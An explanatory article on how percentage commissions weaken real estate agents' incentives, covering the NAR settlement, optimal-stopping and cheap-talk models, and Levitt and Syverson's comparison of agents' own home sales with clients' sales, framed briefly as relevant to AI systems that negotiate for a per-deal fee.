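# Real estate agents selling their own homes and clients' homes: the weak incentive of a percentage commission, and what it predicts for AI delegates paid per deal

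## How houses are sold and how agents are paid

Real estate agents hold state licenses to help people buy and sell property for a fee. *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents in the United States take part in roughly nine of every ten house sales and earn around $100 billion a year in commissions. Economists treat this as a standard case of the principal-agent problem. A client (the principal) hires someone who knows the market better, cannot easily check the advice, and pays in a way that gives the adviser a personal stake in what the client decides. House sales are useful for studying this problem because agents also sell their own homes, which makes them both adviser and owner. A similar problem now arises when AI systems buy, sell or negotiate for people and the companies that run them collect a fee for each completed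 deal.

### One sale, from listing to closing

Suppose an owner wants to sell a house worth about $300,000. Most sellers contact only one agent. The owner and agent sign a listing agreement, under which the agent markets the house and the owner pays a commission if it sells within a stated period. *Improving Competition in Real Estate Transactions* (2007), a US government paper for the OECD, describes this process, which still works the same way apart from some rules on the buyer's side. Under the usual contract, an "exclusive right to sell", the owner owes the commission even if the owner finds the buyer. Under a less common contract, an owner who finds a buyer without the agent's help pays a smaller commission or none.

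The owner decides the asking price, but in practice the listing agent, who acts for the seller, proposes a figure based on recent sales of similar houses nearby. An owner who last sold a house ten years ago has little information for judging that figure. The listing agent then advertises the house and arranges viewings. Usually a different agent, the buyer's agent, picks out the house as a likely match, shows it to the buyers and advises them on how much to offer. A full-service agent also explains financing options and helps with the closing paperwork, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

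When an offer arrives, the listing agent helps the seller judge it, suggests a counteroffer and often bargains directly with the other side. Only the seller can accept an offer, so an agent who wants a quick sale cannot sell the house at a low price alone. But the agent can tell the seller that this offer is a good one and that the next may be worse. The agent can therefore harm the client only through advice, and only if the client doesn't know better.

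Once the seller accepts an offer, the house is "under contract". The deal can still fail if, for example, an inspector finds a bad roof or the bank refuses the buyer's loan. If no such problem arises, the parties go to the closing, where the buyer pays and receives title to the house, and only then do both agents get paid.

### The multiple listing service

Agents learn of one another's listings through a multiple listing service (MLS), a database run jointly by the brokerage firms of a city or region. Members post the houses they have for sale. The country had about 900 of these services when the OECD paper appeared. A typical entry gives the asking price, a detailed description, the listing agent's name and the number of days the house has been on the market. The database also keeps records of completed sales, which agents use as comparisons when they propose an asking price.

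Economists use MLS records in much of their research on how agents treat their clients. One file can hold tens of thousands of sales, with price, features and time on market (the number of days from listing to sale). The files omit some houses, including "pocket listings", which agents market privately to a chosen few. *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (Cornelissen, McCann and Weiland, 2026) surveyed 223 housing counselors, whose clients include first-time buyers, and 46 percent said that such buyers at least sometimes struggled with pocket listings.

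### Six percent, and who keeps it

The customary commission is about 6 percent of the sale price, or $18,000 on the $300,000 house. Traditionally the seller pays all of it, with half going to the listing agent's side and half to the buyer's agent's side, $9,000 each. Each agent works under a brokerage firm, which supplies a brand, office space and training, and takes about half of that side's share. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a 2005 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), therefore puts the individual listing agent's share at 1.5 percent of the price, here $4,500. The agent gets only 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, so holding out for a better price earns the agent little.

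These splits are conventions, and they can vary. In a slow market, a listing agent may offer the buyer's agent well over half the commission to attract scarce buyers, and firms often let their most productive agents keep a larger share. But the conventions can also be very rigid. Grochulski and Wang (2025), in *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission*, examined some 2.6 million Houston listings from 1997 to 2019 and found that 96.5 percent offered the buyer's agent exactly 3 percent, with little difference between cheap and expensive houses. This seems to be partly because agents can steer buyers away from houses that offer them a lower commission.

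Agents are "rewarded only if the property sells" (*Agent Listing Inventory and Sales Performance Study 2013*, 2014), regardless of how much effort they put in. If an owner withdraws a house after the agent has spent four months and a good deal of advertising money on it, the agent earns nothing and loses the advertising money.

### Why the client knows less

Much of the gap comes from practice. The typical member of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' main trade association, has 13 years of experience and handled nine transaction sides in 2025, as Han (2026) reported in *NAR 2026 member profile shows Realtors more experienced*. (A side means acting for one party in one sale.) The typical owner stays in a house for about 13 years, according to the NAR estimate that Buchak and colleagues use. Even counting both the sale and the purchase at each move, that owner would need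 more than 50 years to complete as many deals as the agent does in one.

The agent also has full access to the MLS. Websites such as Zillow have narrowed this advantage, since anyone can now look up asking prices and many past sales. They are less help in judging whether a better offer is likely to come, which is what matters most to a seller who already has one. An agent who has spent the month showing houses in the area has some idea. Once the seller accepts, nobody finds out what the next buyer would have paid, so poor advice is hard to detect.

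### Houses that agents own

State licensing rules generally require agents selling a house in which they have an ownership interest to tell the buyer, and the NAR's code of ethics requires members to do so in writing. These rules are meant to warn buyers that the seller is a professional. As a result, the listing often carries a remark such as "owner is a licensed agent", which lets researchers separate agents' own houses from clients' houses in MLS sales records. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, whose study the NBER summarized, identified roughly 3,300 agent-owned houses this way among 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago. When an agent leaves out the remark, the house is counted as a client's, which would tend to make any gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

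Comparing the two average prices would not settle much, because agents may simply own bigger houses on better streets. The usual remedy is a hedonic regression, a statistical model that explains a house's price by its features, place and date of sale. Say that in one suburb in one year, the sales imply a price of $240,000 for a plain two-bedroom house, $30,000 more for a third bedroom and $15,000 more for a garage. A three-bedroom house with a garage should then sell for $285,000. If agents' own houses of that kind sell for $290,700 on average, the agent-owned premium is 2 percent. Real studies include many more features and usually work with the logarithm of the price:

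log(price) = a + b₁ × bedrooms + b₂ × garage + … + c × agent-owned + error

Here "agent-owned" equals 1 for an agent's house and 0 for a client's, so a value of 0.02 for c means a premium of about 2 percent. The model can control only for features recorded in the data. If agents' houses tend to have newer kitchens and the data don't cover kitchens, c will include the value of those kitchens. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the main dispute about agents' own sales is over this bias.

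### The 2024 settlement and current rates

For decades the National Association of Realtors (NAR) required the listing agent to state in the multiple listing service what the buyer's agent would earn, and the seller paid both agents. Home sellers in Missouri sued the NAR and several large brokerages in 2019, arguing that the system kept commissions artificially high, and a jury awarded them $1.8 billion. In March 2024 the NAR settled for $418 million and agreed to change its rules.

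Banerjee and Paciorek (2025), in *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note, describe the changes. Listing agents may no longer advertise pay for buyers' agents on an MLS, and sellers no longer have to offer any. Buyers must sign an agreement with their own agent that states what the agent will earn. Buchak and colleagues add that buyers must sign it before the first viewing and that the agent may not accept more than the stated amount from any source. The new rules took effect on August 17, 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement two years later, and Williams (2026), in *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*, thinks the rule changes are unlikely to be reversed.

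Sellers may still pay the buyer's agent, as long as they don't make the offer through the MLS. It is less clear how often they do. In a survey by Cornelissen and colleagues, only 26 percent of counselors said that sellers cover this cost "often" or "always". The settlement did not change the form of the listing agent's pay, which is still a percentage of the price, paid at closing and only if the sale closes.

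Commission rates have barely changed. The best recent series, from Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly*, covers only buyers' agents. Their average commission was 2.42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.36 percent a year earlier, when the new rules came in. It was 2.52 percent on houses under $500,000 and 2.22 percent on houses at $1 million or more. Redfin is a brokerage, and its sample of several thousand closed sales per quarter comes from its own agents' listings and deals it referred to partner agents, so it may not match the whole market.

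Other evidence also suggests that commission rates have changed little recently. Anywhere Real Estate, a large brokerage company, reported roughly flat rates for the second quarter of 2025, according to The Real Deal (2025). The researchers Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang found little change in rates and a small rise in the number of buyers without an agent, as Burdick (2025) reported in *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents*. In December 2026, Ostrowski (2026) explained in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* why the savings had still not arrived. Rates have declined slowly, and mostly in earlier years. Banerjee and Paciorek found that the average rate sellers offered to buyers' agents fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent in 2023.

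Listing agents never had to post their own share, so no comparable record exists for the listing side. Most of the available estimates come from companies with something to sell. *Real Estate Agent Commission Fees in 2026* (Stubbs, 2026), written for a site that promotes an agent-matching service, puts the average total commission at 5.70 percent, with 2.88 percent for the listing agent and 2.82 percent for the buyer's agent. The firm Alloy Advisors estimated commissions of $23,000 on a $400,000 resale, or 5.75 percent, as reported in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms* (Han, 2026). Stubbs's figure for the buyer's agent is well above Redfin's, so the listing figure may also be somewhat high.

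Sellers can try to negotiate lower commissions, but most do not. Dickerson (2026) reported a July 2026 survey of 500 recent sellers in *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions*. Only 33 percent of those who had used an agent asked for a lower commission, and 59 percent of sellers did not know that they could decline to pay the buyer's agent. If Stubbs's 2.88 percent is about right and the firm still takes half, the listing agent keeps 1.44 percent of the price, so the older figure of 1.5 percent is still a fair approximation.

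## The arithmetic of a percentage commission

Suppose that waiting a little longer would have raised the sale price of the $300,000 house to $310,000. With the usual 6 percent commission and splits, the seller keeps $9,400 of the extra $10,000, or 94 cents per dollar, and the listing agent gets $150, or 1.5 cents per dollar. The dollar figures come from *Freakonomics*, the book Levitt wrote with the journalist Stephen Dubner, as quoted in The Real Deal's *Freaky explanation for broker effort*.

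The agent's small share of the price weakens the incentive to wait because the agent bears a larger share of the selling costs, paying for much of the advertising and giving up time for showings, open houses and negotiations. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, suppose that these costs come to $200 a week. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price then gains from waiting another week only if the price rises by more than $200 / 0.015, or $13,333. The owner of a $300,000 house would much rather wait a week for a certain offer $13,333 higher, since the extra money is a return of over 4 percent in one week.

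The $200 is an assumption. It should include only the costs that another week adds, so money the agent spent on photographs on the first day doesn't count. Each week also brings some risk that the owner gives up and the agent earns nothing. Owners withdrew about 22 percent of the houses in Levitt and Syverson's Chicago listings before any sale. A 2 percent weekly risk would cost an agent who expects $4,500 about $90 a week, on top of the time and advertising.

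### When to stop waiting

Whoever decides on an offer must choose between accepting it and waiting for a higher one that may never come. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, and selling a house is a standard example. Suppose one new offer arrives each week, always from the same range of prices. The decision-maker pays a cost c each week and keeps a share s of the final price. Let R be the reservation price, the lowest offer the decision-maker would accept. Because the prospects are the same every week, R never changes.

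Now suppose that an offer of exactly R is on the table. Taking it brings sR. Refusing it costs c, and then a new offer X arrives. If X is higher than R, the decider takes it and gains s(X − R). If it is lower, the decider refuses and is back in the same position as a week earlier, having lost only the c. At the reservation price the cost of another week must equal the average gain from it, so c = s × E[max(X − R, 0)]. Dividing by s gives the rule:

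c/s = E[max(X − R, 0)]

The right-hand side is the amount by which the next offer exceeds R, counted as zero when it doesn't, and averaged over all possible offers. It shrinks as R rises, so a person with a high c/s will settle for a low R. Only the ratio c/s matters, so doubling an agent's share of the price has the same effect on the agent's patience as halving the weekly cost.

*Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, a text on optimal stopping from UCLA, derives this rule for a seller who keeps the whole price. It also proves that the rule stays the same if refused buyers are willing to come back. A seller who was right to refuse $305,000 last week has no new reason to accept it now.

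### A worked example

Suppose that the weekly offers are spread evenly between $280,000 and $320,000. The chance that the next offer beats R is (320,000 − R) / 40,000, and when it does, it beats R by (320,000 − R) / 2 on average. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to c/s gives

R = 320,000 − √(80,000 × c/s)

The owner keeps 94 percent of the price. Suppose each week costs the owner $500, which is roughly in line with Levitt and Syverson's estimate of $1,000 to $1,500 a month in interest on a $200,000 house, or about $350 to $520 a week when scaled to a $300,000 house. The owner's c/s is then $532. The agent, with a weekly cost of $200 and a 1.5 percent share, has a c/s of $13,333.

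| Who decides | Weekly cost (c) | Share kept (s) | c/s | Lowest offer accepted | Average price | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $500 | 0.94 | $532 | $313,500 | $316,700 | 6.1 weeks |
| Agent selling their own house | $700 | 0.955 | $733 | $312,300 | $316,200 | 5.2 weeks |
| Agent for a client, low weekly cost | $50 | 0.015 | $3,333 | $303,700 | $311,800 | 2.4 weeks |
| Agent for a client | $200 | 0.015 | $13,333 | $287,300 | $303,700 | 1.2 weeks |
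| Agent on a per-deal fee | $200 | 0 | no limit | any offer | $300,000 | 1 week |

The owner turns down about five offers in six, while the agent would turn down fewer than one in five. If the agent's preference prevails, the agent gains less than $800, which is only a modest reason to hurry the sale, but the client loses more than ten times as much, about $9,800 after commission and waiting costs.

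An agent selling their own house bears both kinds of weekly cost, a total of $700 a week. They also keep 95.5 percent of the price if their firm still takes 1.5 percent and the buyer's side takes 3 percent. They then behave much like an ordinary owner, which is why economists compare agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes.

A per-deal fee is the same at any price and is paid only if the sale closes. An agent paid this way gains nothing from a better offer, so they accept the first one, which is $300,000 on average. The usual 1.5 percent commission has nearly the same effect. An agent earning it would also accept any offer if their weekly cost were $300 instead of $200.

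These numbers are illustrative, and changing some of them changes the results considerably. An agent whose week costs $50 holds out for about $16,000 more than one whose week costs $200. If offers ranged only from $290,000 to $310,000, the agent would take the first one, and the gap between the owner's and the agent's average price would fall from about $13,000 to $7,700. In every version, the agent is less patient than the owner unless a week costs the agent less than about $8.

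Real sales are also more complicated. In the model in *The Home Selling Problem*, estimated on 780 properties in England, the owner can revise the asking price every week, and a higher asking price brings fewer offers. The worked example also assumes that the decider knows the range of offers. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines a seller who doesn't know it and has to learn from the offers that come in. A client selling a first house is in about that position, and the agent is the obvious person to ask whether $300,000 is a good offer.

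### Too little effort and biased advice

In the example, the agent decides whether to accept an offer, but in a real sale only the client can. The weak incentive can still hurt the client, because the agent may work too little or talk the client into selling too soon.

Economists who study the principal-agent problem usually worry about the agent's effort. If an extra open house would take $300 worth of the agent's time and raise the expected price by $5,000, the client would want it. The agent would earn only $75 of that increase, so they would probably skip the open house for a client but hold it for their own home.

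More effort should also sell a house faster. Suppose that harder work brings the owner in the example two offers a week instead of one. The owner can then be choosier, and holds out for $315,400 instead of $313,500. Even so, the average wait drops from 6.1 weeks to 4.3, and the average price rises to $317,700. If agents simply worked harder for themselves than for clients, their own houses would sell sooner and for more money.

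Biased advice has the opposite effect on time on the market. An agent who persuades clients to take early offers, but waits when selling their own house, will sell their own houses later and for more money. Both distortions lower the client's price, so distinguishing them takes more than a price gap. Time on the market can distinguish them, at least in principle, and Levitt and Syverson rely heavily on their finding that agents' own houses took longer to sell.

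The test isn't conclusive, because some kinds of effort could lengthen the wait. If extra advertising occasionally finds a buyer who will pay far more than anyone else, it widens the range of offers, and under the stopping rule a wider range makes it worth waiting longer. Agents could also both work less for clients and hurry them, and the two effects on time would then partly cancel out.

Sharecropping is an older case of the same incentive problem. A sharecropper farms someone else's land and gives the owner part of the harvest, typically half, so a farmer who spends an extra day weeding keeps only half of the extra crop. In *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, Shaban (1987) used data from eight Indian villages where most tenants also owned some land. This allowed Shaban to compare the same household on both kinds of plot, much as Levitt and Syverson compare agents' own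 houses with their clients'. Households put substantially more into the land they owned and got substantially more out of it, which counts against the view that landlords can solve the problem by watching their tenants.

Levitt and Syverson point out that an agent's incentive is far weaker than a sharecropper's, since the agent keeps 1.5 percent of the sale price and the sharecropper keeps 50 percent of the crop. Landlords and tenants also tend to deal with each other year after year, while a home sale is often a one-time deal. The comparison covers only effort, however. Tenants decide how hard to work, but the landlord doesn't depend on their advice about when to sell the crop, as a homeowner depends on an agent's advice about when to sell the house.

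### Why a client may follow advice they know is biased

Biased advice does harm only if clients follow it. But even a client who has read about the $150 can do worse by ignoring an agent who says to take the offer than by following the advice.

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and nobody can verify it. "You won't get a better offer than this" is a fair example. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that when an informed adviser and an uninformed listener want somewhat different things, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies. When the adviser's and listener's interests are closer, the listener can expect to learn more and do better.

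Suppose the best reservation price for a client could be anything from $280,000 to $320,000. The agent knows the best price but always wants the client to go $4,000 lower. If the client believed the agent's figure, the agent would understate it by $4,000. The client would expect this and add the $4,000 back, the agent would understate it further, and soon the client could learn nothing from an exact figure. The client can still rely on a vaguer report, in which the agent says only "strong market" when the best price is above $308,000 and "ordinary market" when it is below. The client then picks the middle of the reported range, $314,000 or $294,000.

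An agent who knows that the right figure is $312,000 would like the client to choose $308,000. That is closer to $314,000 than to $294,000, the client's two possible choices, so the agent tells the truth. If the right figure is $306,000, the agent would like $302,000, which is closer to $294,000, and so truthfully says "ordinary market". These figures come from a standard model that Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT. It assumes that all values are equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen price and the one that side prefers. If the agent's bias were $2,000 instead of $4,000, the agent could credibly distinguish three ranges. At $10,000 or more, the agent could not credibly distinguish any.

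Once a buyer makes an offer, the client can only accept it or wait. Suppose accepting would leave the client somewhere between $10,000 worse off and $10,000 better off than waiting, with every amount equally likely, and the agent knows the amount. Because the agent loses by waiting, the agent recommends accepting unless that would leave the client more than $6,000 worse off.

The agent will say "accept" 80 percent of the time, and a client who follows that advice gains $2,000 on average. The other 20 percent of the time the agent will say "wait", and a client who waits avoids an average loss of $8,000. Even a client who knows exactly how biased the agent is does better by following both pieces of advice. Overall the advice is worth $1,600 to the client, compared with $2,500 for an honest agent's advice. In 30 percent of cases the client accepts an offer they should have refused, but can't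 tell which cases those are. The example's structure follows Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*.

Levitt and Syverson reach the same result for house sales, provided that the agent knows sufficiently more than the client. If the client in the example had good reason to think that accepting would cost more than $4,000 on average, the agent's advice to accept would no longer be persuasive. The harm should therefore be greater where clients know less, which is Levitt and Syverson's second prediction, after the gap itself.

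They also note that an agent's enthusiasm for an offer carries no information about how good it is. Any agent who wants the client to accept has reason to call the offer superb, even if it is barely good enough, so a sensible client will conclude only that the agent recommends accepting. The agent could prove that an offer was really good by promising to pay the client extra for accepting it.

Levitt and Syverson find it surprising that so few sellers pay an independent appraiser to value their home, since an appraiser has no stake in the sale and charges fairly little. One possible reason is that appraisers know less about local prices than agents do. Another is that sellers want the agent's other services anyway.

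A per-deal fee makes the advice much worse. An agent who gets the same fee at any price, and is worse off the longer the sale takes, wants the client to accept every offer. The agent would therefore recommend accepting whether the offer was good or bad, and Smith and Wolitzky both treat this as the case in which a yes-or-no recommendation conveys no information.

There is an exception when the adviser has more than one option to describe. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the seller can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an agent on a per-deal fee who holds two offers for a house has no reason to lie about which is worth more to the client. The agent would mislead the client only about whether to wait for another offer. Wolitzky doubts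 that such honesty is robust, since even a slight preference of the adviser's own could determine the message. For instance, the agent might prefer a buyer who could close a week sooner.

### Early models of the brokerage contract

Economists were analyzing the agent's contract before they had large datasets of agents' own sales. Zorn and Larsen (1986), in *The Incentive Effects of Flat‐Fee and Percentage Commissions for Real Estate Brokers*, concluded that in general neither a flat fee nor a percentage fully aligns the agent's interests with the owner's, and that under some plausible assumptions the two give equivalent incentives. The two are also close in the worked example, where an agent on 1.5 percent sells the house for only $3,700 more than an agent on a per-deal fee, and both sell it for at least $13,000 less than the owner would.

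Zorn and Larsen also found that an owner who uses an agent may do best to list the house for less than they would if the agent fully shared their interests. *Optimal Compensation and Value Added in Commercial Real Estate Brokerage* (2016), which reviews this literature, explains that watching how hard an agent works is costly, so the owner gives up some of the price to bring the agent's interests closer to their own.

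*The Principal‐Agent Relationship in Real Estate Brokerage Services* (Arnold, 1992) seems at first to contradict this. It uses a search model, where offers arrive one after another, to compare a percentage commission, a flat fee and consignment, in which the agent owes the owner a set sum and keeps everything above it. In this model, only the percentage could lead the agent to sell exactly as the owner would want.

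The ratio c/s helps to show why. A flat fee makes s zero, so the agent takes the first offer. Consignment gives the agent every extra dollar, so s is 1, and an agent with a weekly cost of $200 would hold out for $316,000 and wait ten weeks on average. That is too long because the agent ignores the $500 a week the owner pays during the wait. A percentage commission can set s anywhere between zero and 1, and at the right level the agent and the owner have the same ratio of weekly cost to share.

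In the example, however, the right level is about 29 percent, far above 1.5 percent. A week costs the owner and the agent $700 together, and the agent bears $200 of that, so the agent would need two sevenths of the price (leaving aside the firm and the buyer's side). No owner would agree to that without a very large payment in return. Arnold's result is about what some percentage could achieve, so the usual percentage can still do badly.

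*Cost-Sharing Arrangements under Sharecropping* (1986) shows that matching shares of cost to shares of revenue, also a familiar idea in farming, is not the efficient arrangement where landlords can't easily monitor labor. An agent's work is hard to monitor too, so even a commission that led the agent to wait the right length of time for an offer might leave the agent working too little.

Later models don't all support Arnold's result. In a 1996 model by Abdullah Yavas, an arrangement like consignment ranks above both the percentage and the flat fee, according to *Optimal Compensation and Value Added in Commercial Real Estate Brokerage*. The paper also describes a 1981 model by Yinger in which agents put in too much effort overall because they compete for a fixed number of sales. An agent may well do too little for each client and still spend too many hours looking for new ones.

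Competition could also increase the effort agents put into selling a given house. Fisher and Yavas, in *Real Estate Brokerage*, object that the standard theory has one agent and one seller, whereas a house on an MLS has many agents looking for its buyer. They model this as a race in which the first agent to find the buyer earns that side's whole commission, so every agent has a reason to hurry. This is a serious answer to the worry about effort, at least on the buyer's side, but it does little about biased advice, because the client still asks the listing agent whether an offer is good enough.

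In *Residential Real Estate Brokerage as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Anglin and Arnott (1991) asked what contract owners and agents would design if they followed principal-agent theory. Many of the features they predicted do not appear in real contracts. In their judgment, the ordinary commission spreads risk badly, gives agents poor incentives and favors established agents over newcomers. They suggest the commission may survive because the theory neglects the costs of complexity and the value of a contract that works tolerably in many situations.

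Anglin and Arnott also wondered why there are so few dealers in used houses, but found no compelling explanation. A used-car dealer buys the car, resells it and keeps the whole markup, which removes the problem of a tiny share. Levitt and Syverson later pointed to the cost of holding houses until they sell. A dealer who took three to six months to resell a $200,000 house would pay $3,000 to $9,000 in interest, and the house would stand empty in the meantime.

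## Agents' own homes compared with clients' homes

If agents give clients biased advice, their own houses should take longer to sell and sell for more money than similar houses they sell for clients. Levitt and Syverson tested this on eleven years of sales in the Chicago suburbs and found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Both figures also appear in the version published in 2008.

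Other researchers have since repeated the comparison elsewhere. They generally find that agents get higher prices for their own houses, but most don't find that agents wait longer to sell them. This matters because the longer wait was the main evidence that agents give clients bad advice, rather than working too little for them.

### The Chicago sales

The data come from the MLS for northern Illinois and cover 1992 to 2002. Levitt and Syverson used sales from the 34 largest suburbs in Cook County where most houses for sale were detached and few were newly built. They excluded any house that sold twice within three years, since someone may have renovated it for resale in between. The records would show little of that work, and people who renovate houses for a living often hold a real estate license. This and some smaller exclusions left 98,038 sales. Agents were selling their own homes in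 about 3,330 of them, or 3.4 percent.

Listing agents enter the data themselves, and nobody checks it. Levitt and Syverson found more than fifty different entries for whether a house had air conditioning, and many listings lacked the square footage. The model has no measure of floor area or lot size, only counts of bedrooms, bathrooms, other rooms and garage spaces.

Before any controls, agents' own houses sold for $48,445 more than other houses on the same block, about 18 percent of the average price, and took 15 days longer to sell. But they were also visibly better houses, with more bedrooms, bathrooms and fireplaces. The share that were five years old or newer was 4.6 percentage points higher for agents' houses than for others on the same block, though only 1 percent of all the houses sold were that new. Agents' own listings were more likely to mention granite or a renovation, and less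 likely to contain the words "as-is".

Agents who listed their own houses had also typically made around 40 percent fewer sales than agents who listed other houses on the block. Some of the agents selling their own houses may have worked part-time and had more time to spend on each sale.

### Adding controls

Levitt and Syverson ran two hedonic regressions, one for price and one for days on the market. They then repeated both, with each row of the table adding controls to those in the rows above it. The last column subtracts the cost of the extra wait, at an interest rate of 20 percent a year.

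| Controls | Agent-owned premium | Extra days on market | Premium minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, year, number of rooms, garage | 4.8% | 16.9 | 3.9% |
| Age, style, materials, fireplaces, listing agent's number of sales | 4.2% | 11.0 | 3.6% |
| Words in the listing | 3.8% | 10.3 | 3.2% |
| City block | 3.7% | 9.5 | 3.2% |

The last row compares houses on the same block, which share schools, crime rates and public transport. Its estimate is fairly precise for the premium, about 3.1 to 4.3 percent, but imprecise for the wait, about 5 to 14 days.

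These estimates are consistent with the incentives a percentage commission creates. On the median house, which sold for $208,000, the premium is worth about $7,700. An agent who got that much more for a client would earn about $115 extra. If keeping the house on the market costs the agent $200 a week, the extra 9.5 days would cost about $270. The client would gain about $7,200 after commission and pay perhaps $300 to $500 in interest during the wait. When the agent doesn't hold out for the higher price, the client's loss goes to the buyer, who pays less for the house.

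Most of the original gap disappears once the model accounts for the size of the house. Dozens of further controls then lower the premium only from 4.8 to 3.7 percent. Levitt and Syverson take this as a sign that features missing from the records wouldn't lower it much further. That is reasonable if the recorded features and listing words capture the condition of a house fairly well, but they may not. *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets*, a research review (Broxterman and Zhou, 2022), reports that Liu and colleagues found much smaller premiums in Atlanta and Phoenix when a machine-learning procedure chose which listing words to include.

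### Levitt and Syverson's own checks

Agents who sell their own houses may differ from other agents in skill or in where they work, so Levitt and Syverson also compared each agent's own house only with houses the same agent sold for clients. The premium fell to 2.9 percent and the extra wait to 6.5 days, and both remained statistically significant. This is probably their fairest estimate of how agents treat clients, since it holds the agent's skill fixed. The houses may still differ in condition, because an agent with good taste may live in a nicer house than their clients do.

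Another check estimates what the premium would be if the model explained all of the variation in prices. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the share of variation explained rises from 88.6 to 95.8 percent, and the premium falls by half a percentage point. If the premium kept falling at the same rate as that share rose to 100 percent, it would reach 3.4 percent. The same calculation for time on market gives 5.7 extra days.

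The second figure, the extra wait, is much less reliable. Even with every control, the model explains only 38 percent of the variation in time on market, so the calculation has to extend a trend over the other 62 percent. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If the calculation starts from the first row instead of the second, the premium holds up well, at about 3.2 percent, but agents' own houses sell about eight days sooner than clients' houses. That is probably an overcorrection, since much of the variation in waiting is luck in who comes to see the house.

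Other checks support the original result. When Levitt and Syverson dropped about 15,000 houses whose listings contained words such as "foreclosure" or "handyman", the estimates barely changed. Agents' own houses still sold for 3.6 percent more and took 9.2 days longer to sell, so distressed sales by clients don't explain the gap. Agents also asked higher prices for their own houses and were slightly more likely to take them off the market unsold. Agents' own houses spent 135 days on the market per completed sale, counting the days for houses that never sold, compared with 111 for other houses. This comparison has no controls, but it fits the idea that agents would rather keep a house than accept a poor offer.

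### Does the gap grow when clients know less?

Levitt and Syverson tested their second prediction, that the harm is greater where clients know less, in three ways.

Levitt and Syverson first looked at the mix of houses on each block. An owner can learn much more from neighbors' sale prices on a street of nearly identical ranch houses than on one with Victorians, ranches and Tudors. They sorted houses into 21 styles and added up the squared share of each style on each block. A block with only ranches scores 1, and a block split evenly between ranches and colonials scores 0.5. When they divided the blocks into three equal groups, the premium on agents' own homes was 4.3 percent on the most mixed blocks, 3.9 percent in the middle group and 2.3 percent on the most uniform blocks.

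The difference between 4.3 and 2.3 percent is too large to be explained by chance. Bad advice could explain it, but so could omitted-variable bias, which should also be smaller on uniform blocks because similar houses differ less in ways that aren't recorded. Broxterman and Zhou think this bias could explain the pattern just as easily. Time on market doesn't show which explanation is right. Agents' own houses took 9.5 extra days to sell on the mixed blocks, 11.9 on the middle group and 5.1 on the uniform ones, and each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight days.

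Lopez (2021) found that the premium is larger when the agent also holds an appraiser's license, a result Broxterman and Zhou also describe. This is somewhat harder to explain by the mix of houses, but it is what one would expect if agents' advantage comes from knowing prices.

Levitt and Syverson also examined the effect of the internet, which should have narrowed the agents' advantage. During the 1990s, the *Chicago Tribune* began posting sale prices online, sellers gained access to a limited version of the MLS, and websites began offering estimates of house values. The price premium on agents' own homes fell from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 3.2 percent in 1996–1999 and 2.9 percent in 2000–2002. Over the same periods, the extra time those homes spent on the market fell from 15 days to 8 and then to 2.5.

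The fall in the premium only partly matches the growth of the web. Most of it came by the late 1990s, when the web was just starting to spread. After subtracting the cost of waiting, the premium was 2.8 percent in both of the later periods, even though far more sellers were online by the end. The housing market also sped up. Levitt and Syverson's estimates imply that a comparable house sold about 45 days sooner if listed in 2000 than in 1993. When every house sells faster, the difference in days on the market between agents' and clients' homes tends to shrink even if agents' advice doesn't improve.

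The last test uses sales in which the buyer had no separate agent. The listing agent then deals directly with a buyer who may know little about prices, and could push for more money. For clients, agents apparently don't. Clients' houses sold for almost exactly the same price with or without a buyer's agent. But the premium on agents' own houses was 5.2 percent when the buyer had no agent and 3.3 percent otherwise, a difference of 1.9 points. (The introduction to the working paper gives 1.7 points, but its results section and table both give 1.9.)

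Levitt and Syverson attribute this to the commission. An agent who sells a client's house to a buyer without an agent collects both halves of the commission, and doesn't want to risk losing it by bargaining too hard. An agent selling their own house keeps nearly all of any increase in the price, so hard bargaining is worth the risk. The result is good evidence that agents bargain harder for themselves than for clients. It is weaker evidence about their advice, because the buyer is the one who knows too little in this test, and the client may never learn that a higher price was possible.

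### Effort, better houses and patience

Levitt and Syverson considered several other reasons why agents might get more for their own houses. They rejected two, greater effort and better houses, largely because agents' own houses took longer to sell, but both rejections are less firm than they look.

Extra effort alone should make agents' own houses sell for more and sooner, but setting a higher price can slow the sale. *Evidence of Information Asymmetries in the Market for Residential Condominiums* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavas, 2007) models an agent who does both when selling their own property. The agent looks harder for buyers, but each buyer is less likely to buy at the higher price, so the sale could take more or less time. A longer wait therefore shows that agents are choosier about price when the house is theirs, but it doesn't show that they work equally hard for clients. Levitt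 and Syverson accept that extra effort or spending on agents' own houses could account for part of the premium.

The extra wait looks too short to account for the whole premium. In the earlier example, where weekly offers range from $280,000 to $320,000, a seller who waits 10 percent longer gains at most about $1,800 on average, or 0.6 percent of the price. Agents in Chicago waited about 10 percent longer and got 3.7 percent more. For waiting alone to produce that premium, offers would have to span a range at least six times as wide, about $240,000 on a $300,000 house. This suggests that something else contributes a large part of the premium, such as harder work, harder bargaining or better houses.

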